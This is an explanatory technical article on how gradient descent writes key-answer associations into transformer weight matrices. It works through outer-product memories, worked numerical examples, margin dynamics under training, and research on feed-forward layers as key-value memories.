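# How gradient descent writes associations into transformer weight matrices

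## What an associative memory in a weight matrix is, and how it is trained

An associative memory is a matrix that maps the vector for one item to a vector close to that of an associated item, for example from "France" to "Paris". Researchers developed the idea around 1970, partly as a model of how brains might store information. It is now also used to explain how transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, store some of what they learn. Most of a transformer's parameters are entries of weight matrices, tables of numbers that multiply the vectors passing through the network. Training sets these numbers by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error. This can turn a weight matrix into an associative memory even though nobody enters the associations directly. For a single matrix, the mathematics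 can be followed step by step.

### Tokens, embeddings and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of d numbers that represents it, where d is often a thousand or more. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. At the end, the network compares the resulting vector with one output embedding per vocabulary token to predict the next token.

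A single matrix W, with d rows and d columns, receives the embedding e_x of a key token x and returns the vector W e_x. Every possible answer y has an embedding u_y, and the score of y for key x is the inner product u_yᵀ W e_x, which is the sum of the products of the matching components of u_y and W e_x. The score is high when the two vectors point the same way, and the model's answer is the y with the highest score. *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) studies training in this model, with a function f that gives each key x its correct answer f(x). Each pair of x and f(x) is an association.

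An association from a vector e to a vector u can be stored as the outer product u eᵀ, the d-by-d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th component of u times the j-th component of e. Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives u times the number eᵀv, so the output always points along u, and its size depends on how much v overlaps with e. If e has length 1, the matrix sends e to u and every vector orthogonal to e to zero. A memory for several associations is the sum of their outer products.

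### Two associations by hand

Let d = 2 and choose these embeddings, all of length 1:

```
e_France = ( 0.6, 0.8)      u_Paris = ( 0.8, 0.6)
e_Japan  = (−0.8, 0.6)      u_Tokyo = (−0.6, 0.8)
```

The two keys are orthogonal, since 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and so are the two answers. Add the two outer products:

```
W = u_Paris e_Franceᵀ + u_Tokyo e_Japanᵀ

  = [ 0.48  0.64 ]  +  [  0.48  −0.36 ]  =  [  0.96  0.28 ]
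    [ 0.36  0.48 ]     [ −0.64   0.48 ]     [ −0.28  0.96 ]
```

We read the memory by multiplying W by a key. For France, the first component of the result is 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the second is −0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is u_Paris. The key for Japan returns (−0.6, 0.8), which is u_Tokyo. For France, Paris scores 1 and Tokyo scores 0. Each of the four entries of W is the sum of a term from the France association and a term from the Japan association, so no single entry stores the capital of France.

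Recall is perfect here because the keys are orthogonal. If Japan's key is instead (1, 0), whose inner product with France's key is 0.6, and W is rebuilt in the same way, the key for France returns u_Paris + 0.6 u_Tokyo. Paris still scores 1, but Tokyo now scores 0.6, so the answer is still right but by a smaller margin. Tokyo's score equals the inner product of the two keys, which for keys of length 1 is their key correlation ρ.

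### Why random vectors nearly avoid the problem

In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly orthogonal to one another, but far more can be nearly orthogonal, and random vectors usually are when d is large. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. For d = 2 that is 0.7, which is far from orthogonal, but for d = 1,024 it is 0.03. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) relies on this property to treat a transformer's weight matrices as sums of outer products.

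Small overlaps still add up when there are many of them. If W is the plain sum of N outer products, the score of answer y for key x is

```
u_yᵀ W e_x = Σ_x' (u_yᵀ u_f(x')) (e_x'ᵀ e_x)
```

where x' runs over all stored keys. For the correct answer, the term x' = x contributes 1. Every other term is a product of two small overlaps, so its size is about 1/d, and because the signs are random the N − 1 terms together come to about √N/d rather than N/d. A wrong answer that belongs to some other key has the same pile of tiny terms plus two larger ones of about 1/√d each. With d = N = 1,024 and a different answer for every key, a typical wrong answer scores around 0.05 in either direction, and the strongest of the thousand wrong answers scores somewhat under 0.2. The correct answer scores about 1. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*,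 use this plain sum to show that N can even exceed d by a wide margin before recall fails.

Training gives tokens with similar meanings similar vectors, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the embeddings of large language models are not spread evenly over all directions. The paper's bound on how well a feed-forward layer recalls facts has one penalty for keys that are crowded together and another for answers that are. The figure of 1/√d is therefore best read as the favourable case.

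### Probabilities, loss and margin

Training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with W, and "the highest score wins" does not provide one. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

```
p_W(y | x) = exp(u_yᵀ W e_x) / Σ_z exp(u_zᵀ W e_x)
```

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the data. If key x makes up a share p(x) of the data, the loss is

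```
L(W) = − Σ_x p(x) log p_W(f(x) | x)
```

so errors on common tokens cost more than errors on rare ones.

The margin of an association is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest rival. Recall is correct when the margin is positive. With only two possible answers the margin alone fixes the probability, as the two versions of the France and Japan memory show:

| Matrix | Margin | Probability of the correct answer | Loss |
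|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal keys | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Keys with overlap 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Orthogonal keys, W multiplied by 5 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Keys with overlap 0.6, W multiplied by 5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

All four matrices give the right capital for both countries, yet their losses differ by a factor of more than 70. Multiplying W by a larger number changes no answer and lowers the loss each time. As Cabannes and colleagues note, the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, but it may have no minimum at any finite W. A matrix that already recalls everything therefore keeps growing as long as training continues. This also means that margins can be compared fairly only between matrices of the same overall size.

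A barely positive margin may not be enough for accurate recall inside a full network. Garcia and colleagues trained a small transformer that had only attention, froze it, and inserted feed-forward layers of various widths that already stored a set of facts. The layers answered every clean key correctly as soon as their smallest margin rose above zero. The whole model's accuracy lagged until that margin was clearly larger than zero, because the feed-forward layer receives a noisy version of the key from attention.

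### Gradient descent and gradient flow

The gradient ∇L(W) is a matrix of the same shape as W that records how fast the loss rises as each entry increases. Gradient descent takes repeated steps against it:

```
W_new = W − η ∇L(W)
```

The learning rate η scales each step. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, in which W moves along a continuous path. It is much easier to solve exactly, and many theoretical results hold only for it. Under gradient flow, a larger η only moves W faster along the same path. Under gradient descent, it can also change the path, because a long step can overshoot. Training in practice differs further from gradient flow because it estimates each gradient from a random batch of data and usually rescales it before the step.

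Bietti and colleagues prove that, when the embeddings are fixed, each gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of outer products of answers and keys. A matrix W trained by gradient descent therefore has the same form as the hand-built matrix above, but with unequal weights. If W starts out random, its starting values add only a little noise to the scores when d is large.

### From correlation matrices to transformers

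The outer-product memory is much older than this training method. In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969), Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins proposed their device as an improvement on the hologram, then a popular model of memory. In *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971), Willshaw contrasted a computer's store, where each location is used for one message, with a distributed store, where one location can be used for several. His best models were non-linear. In a binary version of the matrix, an entry is set to 1 when any stored pair uses it, and a threshold reduces noise in the output.

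Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, dropped these non-linear steps and wrote the memory as a constant times the sum of the outer products of each data vector with its key. He showed that recall is perfect when all keys are orthogonal and called the error in other cases "crosstalk". He also proposed using such a matrix to classify patterns, with one output element per class and the largest output as the decision, the same rule that selects a language model's top-scoring token. Kohonen added each pair's outer product at the same strength, whatever the matrix already held, whereas the size of each gradient descent update depends on the current prediction.

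Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested how well the idea fits a trained transformer. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by one matrix, applies a non-linear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

```
Σ_i g(k_iᵀ x) v_i
```

where k_i is a row of the first matrix and v_i a row of the second. Without g this is exactly a sum of outer products v_i k_iᵀ applied to x. In a 16-layer model with d = 1,024 and 4,096 such rows per layer, the team sampled 160 rows k_i and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every row, such as sentences ending in a time range.

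The evidence on the v_i was much weaker. In the top layers, the token that v_i favoured matched the actual next token of the strongest fragment in up to 3.5 per cent of cases. That is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but it covers only a small minority of rows. In at least about 68 per cent of the examples, a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its rows. These results fit a distributed memory better than one in which each row stores one fact.

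Later work has partly supported this reading and narrowed it. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared the rows of feed-forward layers in five models with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split a model's activity into interpretable features. The two approaches scored in a similar range on a standard set of tests, but some of those tests only weakly separate good features from bad ones. For example, when classifiers identified concepts from Gemma-2-2B's activations, the feed-forward rows scored 0.83, the autoencoder 0.85, and a transformer with random weights 0.80.

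In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested where models recall facts. They added noise to the embedding of a sentence's subject, restored the clean activity of one component at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers did in Qwen and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen. The attention result is less secure, because cutting the Qwen attention layers barely reduced the effect, and the team needed a cruder intervention, blocking a component's output altogether, to confirm it.

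Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, one can rewrite any feed-forward layer exactly as an outer-product memory, provided the keys first pass through the layer's own non-linear function and a rescaling. The proof does not depend on the model family. It also holds for an untrained layer, so it establishes the form of the computation but not which facts a given layer has stored. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes attention in the same way. The pairs that attention collects from the current text disappear when the model finishes its answer, while pairs in a weight matrix, including the weight matrices inside attention layers, remain.

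### What the theory leaves out, and what it varies

Most mathematical work on how these memories form makes the same three simplifications:

- The embeddings stay fixed while W learns. Nichani and colleagues justify this by noting that embeddings serve the whole network, so a matrix responsible for one subtask cannot reshape them to suit itself.
- The map is linear. This helps in one respect, because the vectors inside a transformer are usually sums of several embeddings and a linear W handles each part separately. The cost, as Bietti and colleagues explain, is that W must send e_1 + e_2 to W e_1 + W e_2, so it cannot give the combination an unrelated answer of its own.
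- Each key has one answer. Language often breaks this rule, since "a city in France" has many correct completions. With a single answer the target probability is 1, which no finite score reaches, and this is why W grows without end. If each key had several possible answers, training could settle at finite scores.

In this model, six things determine what the matrix stores, in what order, and how securely. The first is token frequency p(x), which is very uneven in real text, where the frequency of the i-th most common word falls roughly as i to the power −a. Key correlation ρ sets how much one association interferes with another, and the learning rate η sets how far each step can overshoot. The size of the matrix relative to the number of associations N also matters. So does factorization, because networks often store a memory as a product of two trained matrices, and many different pairs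 can give the same product. The last is the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into an update. Plain gradient descent uses the gradient as it is, Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, and Muon makes the update about equally strong in all directions.

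## One gradient step on one matrix writes a frequency-weighted sum of outer products

If a single matrix W starts at zero and the embeddings stay fixed, one step of plain gradient descent is enough to store associations. The chain rule gives the formula for this step, and the same formula applies to every later step.

### The gradient for a single example

Suppose the data contain key x followed by answer y. Let s_z = u_zᵀ W e_x be the score of each possible answer z. The loss on this example is

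```
ℓ = − log p_W(y | x) = − s_y + log Σ_z exp(s_z)
```

A small increase in s_z raises the second term at a rate equal to the softmax probability of z. If z is the correct answer, the increase also lowers the first term at rate 1. Therefore

```
∂ℓ/∂s_z = p_W(z | x) − 1[z = y]
```

where 1[z = y] is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. In the score s_z, the entry in row i and column j of W multiplies the i-th component of u_z and the j-th component of e_x, so the derivative of s_z with respect to W is the outer product u_z e_xᵀ. Multiplying the two derivatives and adding over all answers gives

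```
∇ℓ = Σ_z (p_W(z | x) − 1[z = y]) u_z e_xᵀ
   = (ū_W(x) − u_y) e_xᵀ        with  ū_W(x) = Σ_z p_W(z | x) u_z
```

The vector ū_W(x) is the mean of all answer vectors, weighted by their currently predicted probabilities. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this example adds η (u_y − ū_W(x)) e_xᵀ to W. This pushes the output for key x towards the correct answer vector and away from the predicted mean.

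The loss averages over the data. Let p(y | x) be the share of x's occurrences in which the answer is y, which is 1 for y = f(x) when each key has a single answer. The full step is then

```
W_new = W + η Σ_x Σ_y p(x) (p(y | x) − p_W(y | x)) u_y e_xᵀ
```

Bietti and colleagues give this result in their first lemma. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same gradient as a product of three factors: how often the key occurs, how wrong the prediction is (the residual), and the outer product that links key to answer. Once the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, the residuals are zero and the matrix stops changing.

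When a step uses a random batch, the key's share of that batch replaces each p(x) in the formula. A key with frequency 0.1 is missing from about a third of batches of ten examples, and steps on those batches write nothing for it.

### Every later W has the same form

The step only ever adds multiples of the outer products u_y e_xᵀ. If W starts at zero, then after t steps

```
W_t = Σ_x Σ_y a_t(x, y) u_y e_xᵀ

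a_t(x, y) = η p(x) Σ_{s<t} (p(y | x) − p_{W_s}(y | x))
```

The coefficient a_t(x, y) is a running total of residuals, scaled by the learning rate and the key's frequency. Weight decay, which shrinks W by a fixed factor at every step, changes these coefficients, but gradient descent still writes a weighted sum of the same outer products. Optimizers that rescale each entry of the gradient separately, such as Adam, generally do not.

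A vector orthogonal to every key in the training data maps to zero however long training lasts, because each term of the sum maps it to zero. The residuals for a key add up to zero over all answers, so its weights do too. When gradient descent increases the weight on the correct answer, it therefore decreases the total weight on the others by the same amount.

The memory for France and Japan shows the difference from the hand-built sum, which scored Paris 1 and Tokyo 0 for France. If the two keys are equally common and η = 4, one gradient step from zero produces

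```
W_1 = (u_Paris − u_Tokyo) (e_France − e_Japan)ᵀ
```

Paris now scores 1 and Tokyo scores −1 for France. The matrix is a single outer product, even though it covers two questions, because the step stores only the difference between the two answers.

More generally, the first step from zero equals Kohonen's correlation matrix with each pair weighted by its frequency, minus the outer product of the average answer vector and the average key. When the answer vectors are orthonormal (orthogonal and of length 1), the subtracted term shifts the scores of all answers to a given key by the same amount, so the margins don't change. When the answer vectors share a common direction, the term removes part of that direction.

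### Three associations after one step

Let three keys and their three answers be orthonormal, with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let η = 10. Since W = 0, every score is 0 and every answer has probability 1/3. The residual is 2/3 for the correct answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. Multiplying by η p(x), which is 6, 3 and 1 for the three keys, gives the weights:

```
              key 1    key 2    key 3
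answer 1        4       −1      −0.33
answer 2       −2        2      −0.33
answer 3       −2       −1       0.67
```

Because the vectors are orthonormal, these weights are also the scores. Each margin is the diagonal entry minus the largest other entry in its column.

| Key | Frequency | Margin | Probability of the correct answer | Share of the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.995 | 3% |
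| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.58 | 64% |

This one step lowers the average loss from 1.10 to 0.087 and makes recall correct for all three keys. The rarest key makes up a tenth of the data but accounts for almost two-thirds of the remaining loss. In later steps the residuals differ between keys, and Li and colleagues prove that the loss on each association eventually falls in inverse proportion to the product of the association's frequency and the number of steps.

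The margin after the first step is exactly η p(x) however many answers there are. With N possible answers, the correct one scores η p(x)(1 − 1/N) and every other one −η p(x)/N, and the difference does not depend on N. The probability does:

```
p(correct) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−η p(x)))
```

A margin of 6 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.995 when there are three possible answers, but only 0.008 when there are 50,000, a realistic vocabulary size. The correct answer still has the highest score, but a probability of one half would require a margin of almost 11.

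A step this large does no harm here, partly because the keys are orthogonal, so writing one leaves the scores of the others unchanged. If key 3 overlapped key 1 by ρ, its margin after the step would be 1 − 6ρ, so an overlap above 1/6 would make key 3 return key 1's answer. Such interference limits how many associations one step can recover.

Second, each key has a single answer, so the score for that answer can't be too high. Suppose instead that key 1 has answers 1, 2 and 3 with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One step then gives them scores of 2.2, −0.8 and −1.4. The order is right, but softmax gives answer 1 a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.70, and the next step has to undo part of the write. The scores after one step are proportional to the frequencies minus 1/N, whereas an exact fit needs scores equal to the logarithms of the frequencies, up to a constant, as in the matrix that Bietti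 and colleagues build by hand to store which token follows which. No single learning rate makes one step match the exact fit for all keys. With the same learning rate and split of answers, a key of frequency 0.1 would reach a probability of only 0.46 for its top answer.

Transformers usually normalise vectors between layers, and this weakens the link between frequency and storage. Bietti and colleagues derive the gradient for a matrix W whose output W e_x is rescaled to length 1 before scoring. The residual still sets the size of the update, but the update leaves out the part of the answer vector that points along W e_x. Once the output points at the correct answer, further examples add almost nothing in that direction. They suggest that frequent and rare tokens would end up with more similar weights, though they do not test this. The first step is not affected, because the output of a random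 starting matrix is nearly orthogonal to every answer vector.

### Inputs that mix several vectors

The same derivation covers the mixed inputs that occur inside a transformer, such as a token's embedding plus a vector for its position. An arbitrary input vector h simply takes the place of e_x. Grouping the examples by their answer k gives the second lemma of Bietti and colleagues:

```
W_new = W + η Σ_k p(k) u_k (μ_k − μ̂_k)ᵀ

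μ_k = average of h over the examples whose answer is k
μ̂_k = average of h × p_W(k | h) / p(k) over all examples
```

Here p(k) is the frequency of answer k. The average μ_k describes the inputs that actually come with answer k, and μ̂_k describes the inputs for which the model currently predicts k. The formula depends on the inputs only through these averages. With enough data, a component of h that varies at random across examples therefore contributes only its average, and it cancels if that average is the same in μ_k and μ̂_k.

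Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with a copying task. The input is h = e_y + r_t, the embedding of a token y plus a vector r_t for a random position t, and the correct answer is y itself. All N tokens are equally common, and the position is irrelevant. At W = 0 every prediction is 1/N, so μ̂_k is simply the average of all inputs. Write r̄ for the average position vector and ē for the average token embedding. Then

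```
μ_k  = e_k + r̄
μ̂_k = ē + r̄
W_1  = (η/N) Σ_k u_k (e_k − ē)ᵀ
```

The position has disappeared from the matrix, although every training input included it. When the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the correct answer scores about η/N and every other answer scores close to zero, whatever position vector comes with the token. For large N and enough positions, one step gives an almost perfect classifier. This step is highly idealised because it assumes unlimited data and a dimension large enough for near-orthogonality.

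Unlimited data matters here because gradient descent on a single example would write u_y (e_y + r_t)ᵀ, apart from the centring term, and so store the position as strongly as the token. The position term disappears only when the gradient is averaged over many positions.

The position must also be independent of the answer in the data. Suppose two tokens are equally common, and token 1 always appears at position 1 and token 2 at position 2. The difference μ_1 − μ̂_1 is then half of (e_1 − e_2) plus half of (r_1 − r_2), so the matrix stores position and token with equal weight. If token 1 is then presented at position 2, both answers score zero. If each token instead appears at its usual position only three-quarters of the time, position has half the weight of the token. Gradient descent filters out features that do not predict the answer in the training data, and these are not always the features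 a person would consider irrelevant.

Equal answer frequencies also help in the copying task. If some answers are more common, p(k) no longer equals the starting prediction 1/N, and the average position vector leaves a remainder (p(k) − 1/N) r̄ in the write for answer k, which favours common answers at every position. With the frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the earlier example, η = 10 and T orthonormal position vectors, this remainder lowers the rarest token's margin after one step from 1 to 1 − 5/T. The margin is 0.5 with ten positions, and with fewer than five the matrix's top output for the rarest token is wrong.

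In a simplified two-layer transformer, Bietti and colleagues use this lemma to show that three gradient steps, each on a different matrix, can build an induction head.

### The first steps of a transformer trained on real text

Those three steps change one matrix at a time. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analyse gradient descent training all the matrices of a transformer together on ordinary text. Their model has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and each token's embedding is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The embeddings are therefore exactly orthonormal, but their dimension must be as large as the vocabulary. Each layer has an attention matrix, which determines which earlier tokens the layer draws on, and a value matrix, which transforms what it takes from them. One output matrix then turns the result into scores.

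If all of these start at zero, the first step changes only the output matrix. The gradient for the other matrices has to pass through the output matrix on its way back from the loss, and multiplying by zero gives zero. The output matrix receives

```
η B(x, y),   B(x, y) = p(x) (p(y | x) − 1/N)
```

where x is the current token, y the next one and N the vocabulary size. This is the one-matrix formula again, with every prediction at 1/N. B is the first of three statistics of the text, which the paper calls basis functions and from which Im and colleagues build every matrix:

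- The bigram mapping B records which token directly follows which. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, "red" is strongly linked to "truck" and "balloon".
- The interchangeability mapping, BᵀB, links two tokens that tend to follow the same tokens. It gives "she" and "he" for "they". It also gives "sad" for "happy", since opposites fit into the same places in a sentence.
- The context mapping records which tokens appear anywhere earlier in the text before a given token. For "fish" it gives "pond", "lake" and "boat".

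The value matrix starts to change at the second step, and to leading order it is the product of the context and bigram mappings. The attention matrices and the relative-position weights start to change at the third. In the theory, the attention matrix comes from scoring each earlier token by how well it predicts the next token, using the interchangeability and context mappings together, and then assigning that score to the current token. Attention therefore starts to put more weight on earlier tokens that help predict the next one.

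The matrices also grow at different speeds. While predictions stay close to uniform, every step adds nearly the same ηB to the output matrix, so after s steps it is about sηB. The gradient for the value matrix is proportional to the output matrix, so the value matrix grows with the square of sη. The gradient for the attention matrix depends on both, and the attention matrix grows with the fourth power of sη.

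| Matrix | First changes at step | Approximate factor after s steps | Loss without its leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | sη | 8.29 |
| Value | 2 | (sη)²/2 | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Attention | 3 | (sη)⁴/8 | 5.35 to 5.36 |

The last column comes from an experiment on a trained three-layer model with a loss of 5.35. Im and colleagues removed the component their theory predicts from one matrix at a time and measured the loss again. Without the predicted part of the output matrix, the model did slightly worse than uniform guessing, which gives a loss of 8.01 for its vocabulary of 3,000 words. Removing the predicted part of an attention matrix barely changed the loss, as the fourth power would suggest.

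They measured the match between trained and predicted matrices by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes. They trained the model on TinyStories for 100 passes through the data, with sequences of 200 tokens. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 for any type of matrix. A second model, trained for ten passes with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces, gave almost the same result. At a learning rate of 0.05, every matrix had a similarity of at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

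The proof covers far less of training. It requires sη to stay below both 1/(12L) and 5/(8√T), where L is the number of layers and T the sequence length. For three layers and 200 tokens the limit is about 0.028, which a learning rate of 0.005 exceeds after five steps, while the experiment ran for about 3,200. The approximation evidently holds well beyond the range the theorem covers, but the theorem does not explain why.

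Training is also not finished at a loss of 5.35, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 210 for the correct next word. The model is much better than chance at that point but still poor. A similarity of 0.7 means that the predicted direction accounts for only about half of the matrix's squared size. These results are strong evidence about the early phase of training but weaker evidence about a finished model.

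Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Its matrices do not correspond one to one with those in the theory, because it has feed-forward layers and many attention heads per layer. The researchers therefore passed each vocabulary token through the model on its own and compared the pattern of similarities between tokens with the pattern that the three statistics predict. Early in training, the two patterns agreed strongly in every layer for the token representations, and in every layer but the first for attention. The agreement then weakened gradually, beginning with the earlier layers. Individual attention heads diverged from one another faster in layer 13 than in layers 2 or 24.

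This comparison is less direct than the one on TinyStories because different weights can produce the same similarities between tokens. It still suggests that the statistics that dominate the simple model's first steps also shape the early training of a standard transformer.

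## Associations that do not interfere, trained to convergence

Gradient writes for orthogonal keys do not interfere, so each association trains as if it were alone in the matrix. Cabannes and colleagues can therefore solve the whole course of training by tracking one number per key, its margin.

### The margin equation

Start with two possible answers. For key x, a gradient step raises the score of the correct answer and lowers that of the rival, both in proportion to the residual, which is 1/(1 + exp m) at margin m. If all embeddings have length 1 and the two answers are orthogonal, the step is

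```
m_new = m + η c / (1 + exp m)        with  c = 2 p(x)
```

Under gradient flow this becomes a differential equation. Starting from W = 0, where the margin is zero, its solution is

```
(1 + exp m) dm = c dt
m + exp m = c t + 1
```

(The main text of the paper omits the 1, but the equation fails at t = 0 without it.) While m is small, the left side and the margin both grow at a steady rate. Once exp m dominates, the margin follows log(ct), and each further unit of margin takes about e ≈ 2.7 times as much training as the one before.

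| Margin | Value of ct needed | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 152 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.99995 |

The frequency p(x) appears only in the product ct, so all keys follow the same curve at speeds proportional to their frequencies. A key a hundred times rarer takes exactly a hundred times as long to reach any given margin.

Gradient descent with finite steps progresses faster than this curve because it applies the residual from the start of each step to the whole step, whereas under gradient flow the residual shrinks along the way. No learning rate is too large here, and from any starting matrix one sufficiently large step makes every answer correct. The paper's appendix gives a lower bound of log(1 + ηct) on the margin after t steps, but its proof supports only log(1 + ηct/2), which also grows logarithmically.

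### More than two answers

With N possible answers and a start from zero, all the wrong answers for a key keep equal scores, so one margin still describes everything:

```
one step:        m_new = m + η p(x) N / (exp m + N − 1)
gradient flow:   exp m − 1 + (N − 1) m = N p(x) t
```

If the starting matrix gives some wrong answers higher scores than others, the gaps shrink towards zero during training. Cabannes and colleagues show that under gradient flow the difference exp(−s_i) − exp(−s_j) stays constant for any two wrong answers with scores s_i and s_j. Suppose two wrong answers start at scores of 0 and −2. By the time the first has fallen to −5, the second is at −5.04.

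The more possible answers there are, the larger the margin gets before its growth slows. While exp m is small compared with N − 1, the margin grows at a nearly constant rate of p(x). Growth slows around m = log(N − 1), where the correct answer has a probability of one half. With three answers, this margin is 0.7. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a key needs ηt ≈ 12/p(x) to reach it, so a key that makes up a millionth of the data needs about 12 million steps at η = 1.

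### How rare associations catch up

The earlier example had three keys with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, three orthonormal answers and η = 10. One step produced margins of 6, 3 and 1. The step formula above gives the rest:

| Steps | Margin, key 1 | Margin, key 2 | Margin, key 3 | Gap between keys 1 and 3 | Smallest margin ÷ norm of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 6.04 | 3.41 | 1.64 | 4.41 | 0.28 |
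| 10 | 6.34 | 4.66 | 3.33 | 3.01 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 1.79 | 0.65 |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1.79 | 0.71 |

The second step adds 0.04 to the margin of key 1 and 0.64 to that of key 3, although key 1 occurs six times as often. After the first step, the model puts only 0.5 per cent of its probability for key 1 on wrong answers, against 42 per cent for key 3. The residual for key 3 is therefore about 86 times larger, which outweighs the difference in frequency. This effect is called saturation. A well-learned association has almost no residual left, so further examples of it barely change the weights.

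Late in training the two effects balance exactly, because a key's residual becomes inversely proportional to its frequency. The product of residual and frequency, which sets the size of the write, is then the same for every key, and all margins grow by about 1/t at step t. The keys also come to contribute equally to the remaining loss. Key 3 accounts for 64 per cent of it after one step, but after a hundred steps the three keys account for 29, 35 and 36 per cent.

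Cabannes and colleagues note that large learning rates help the rare associations catch up. In the example, gradient flow run for the same total time as the first step (ηt = 10) would give margins of 2.6, 1.8 and 0.8. The single large step took the frequent key's margin far past its gradient-flow value and into saturation, where it nearly stopped growing. It also took the rare key's margin slightly past its gradient-flow value.

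Rarer keys never fully catch up, though. For large t the margin of key x is close to log(N p(x) η t), so the gap between the margins of keys x and x′ tends to log(p(x)/p(x′)). For keys 1 and 3 this is log 6 ≈ 1.79.

### The max-margin limit

From a zero start, the matrix at any time is

```
W_t = Σ_x m_x(t) (u_f(x) − ū) e_xᵀ
```

where ū is the average of the answer vectors and m_x(t) the margin of key x. Inserting the late-training margins splits it into two parts:

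```
W_t ≈ log(ηt) Σ_x (u_f(x) − ū) e_xᵀ  +  Σ_x log(N p(x)) (u_f(x) − ū) e_xᵀ
```

The first sum grows without bound, while the second stays fixed and contains all the dependence on frequency. Dividing by log t therefore removes that dependence in the limit, and W_t/log t converges to Σ_x (u_f(x) − ū) e_xᵀ. Cabannes and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 3 for gradient flow from any starting matrix, and argue informally that it also holds for gradient descent. They state the limit up to a constant, which works out to 1, although their appendix gives another value.

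This limit is the max-margin solution, which has the largest possible smallest margin for a given Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). Orthogonal keys each use their own part of the matrix, so if one margin is larger than another, shrinking the part that produces the larger one leaves room to raise the smaller one without increasing the norm. The best matrix of a given norm therefore has equal margins. In the example, the smallest margin divided by the norm can be at most 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the last column of the table approaches that value.

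The result is a special case of a theorem about linear classifiers. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied data that some linear classifier can label perfectly, trained without any penalty on large weights. They proved that the weights after t steps are

```
w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t)
```

where ŵ points in the max-margin direction and r(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Nothing in the loss mentions margins, so researchers call this preference an implicit bias of gradient descent. The cause is the exponential tail of the loss. An example with margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−m). As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, and the weights end up as a combination of those examples alone. The same paper extends the theorem to cross-entropy with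 many classes, which covers a matrix memory whose keys are the data points and whose answers are the classes. It does not require orthogonal keys, but it does require a small enough learning rate, and with correlated keys the route to the limit is much less smooth. In the orthogonal case every key has the same margin in the limit, so none of them drops out.

### Frequency as a weight on the loss

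In the loss, a key's frequency p(x) acts as an importance weight, a factor used to make some examples count more. If frequency doesn't affect the limit, importance weights shouldn't either. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this holds in real networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with weight ratios between the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer clearly depended on the weights. On a given test image, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on average, compared with 78 per cent of models that differed only in their random starting weights. A language model fine-tuned to detect paraphrases behaved similarly.

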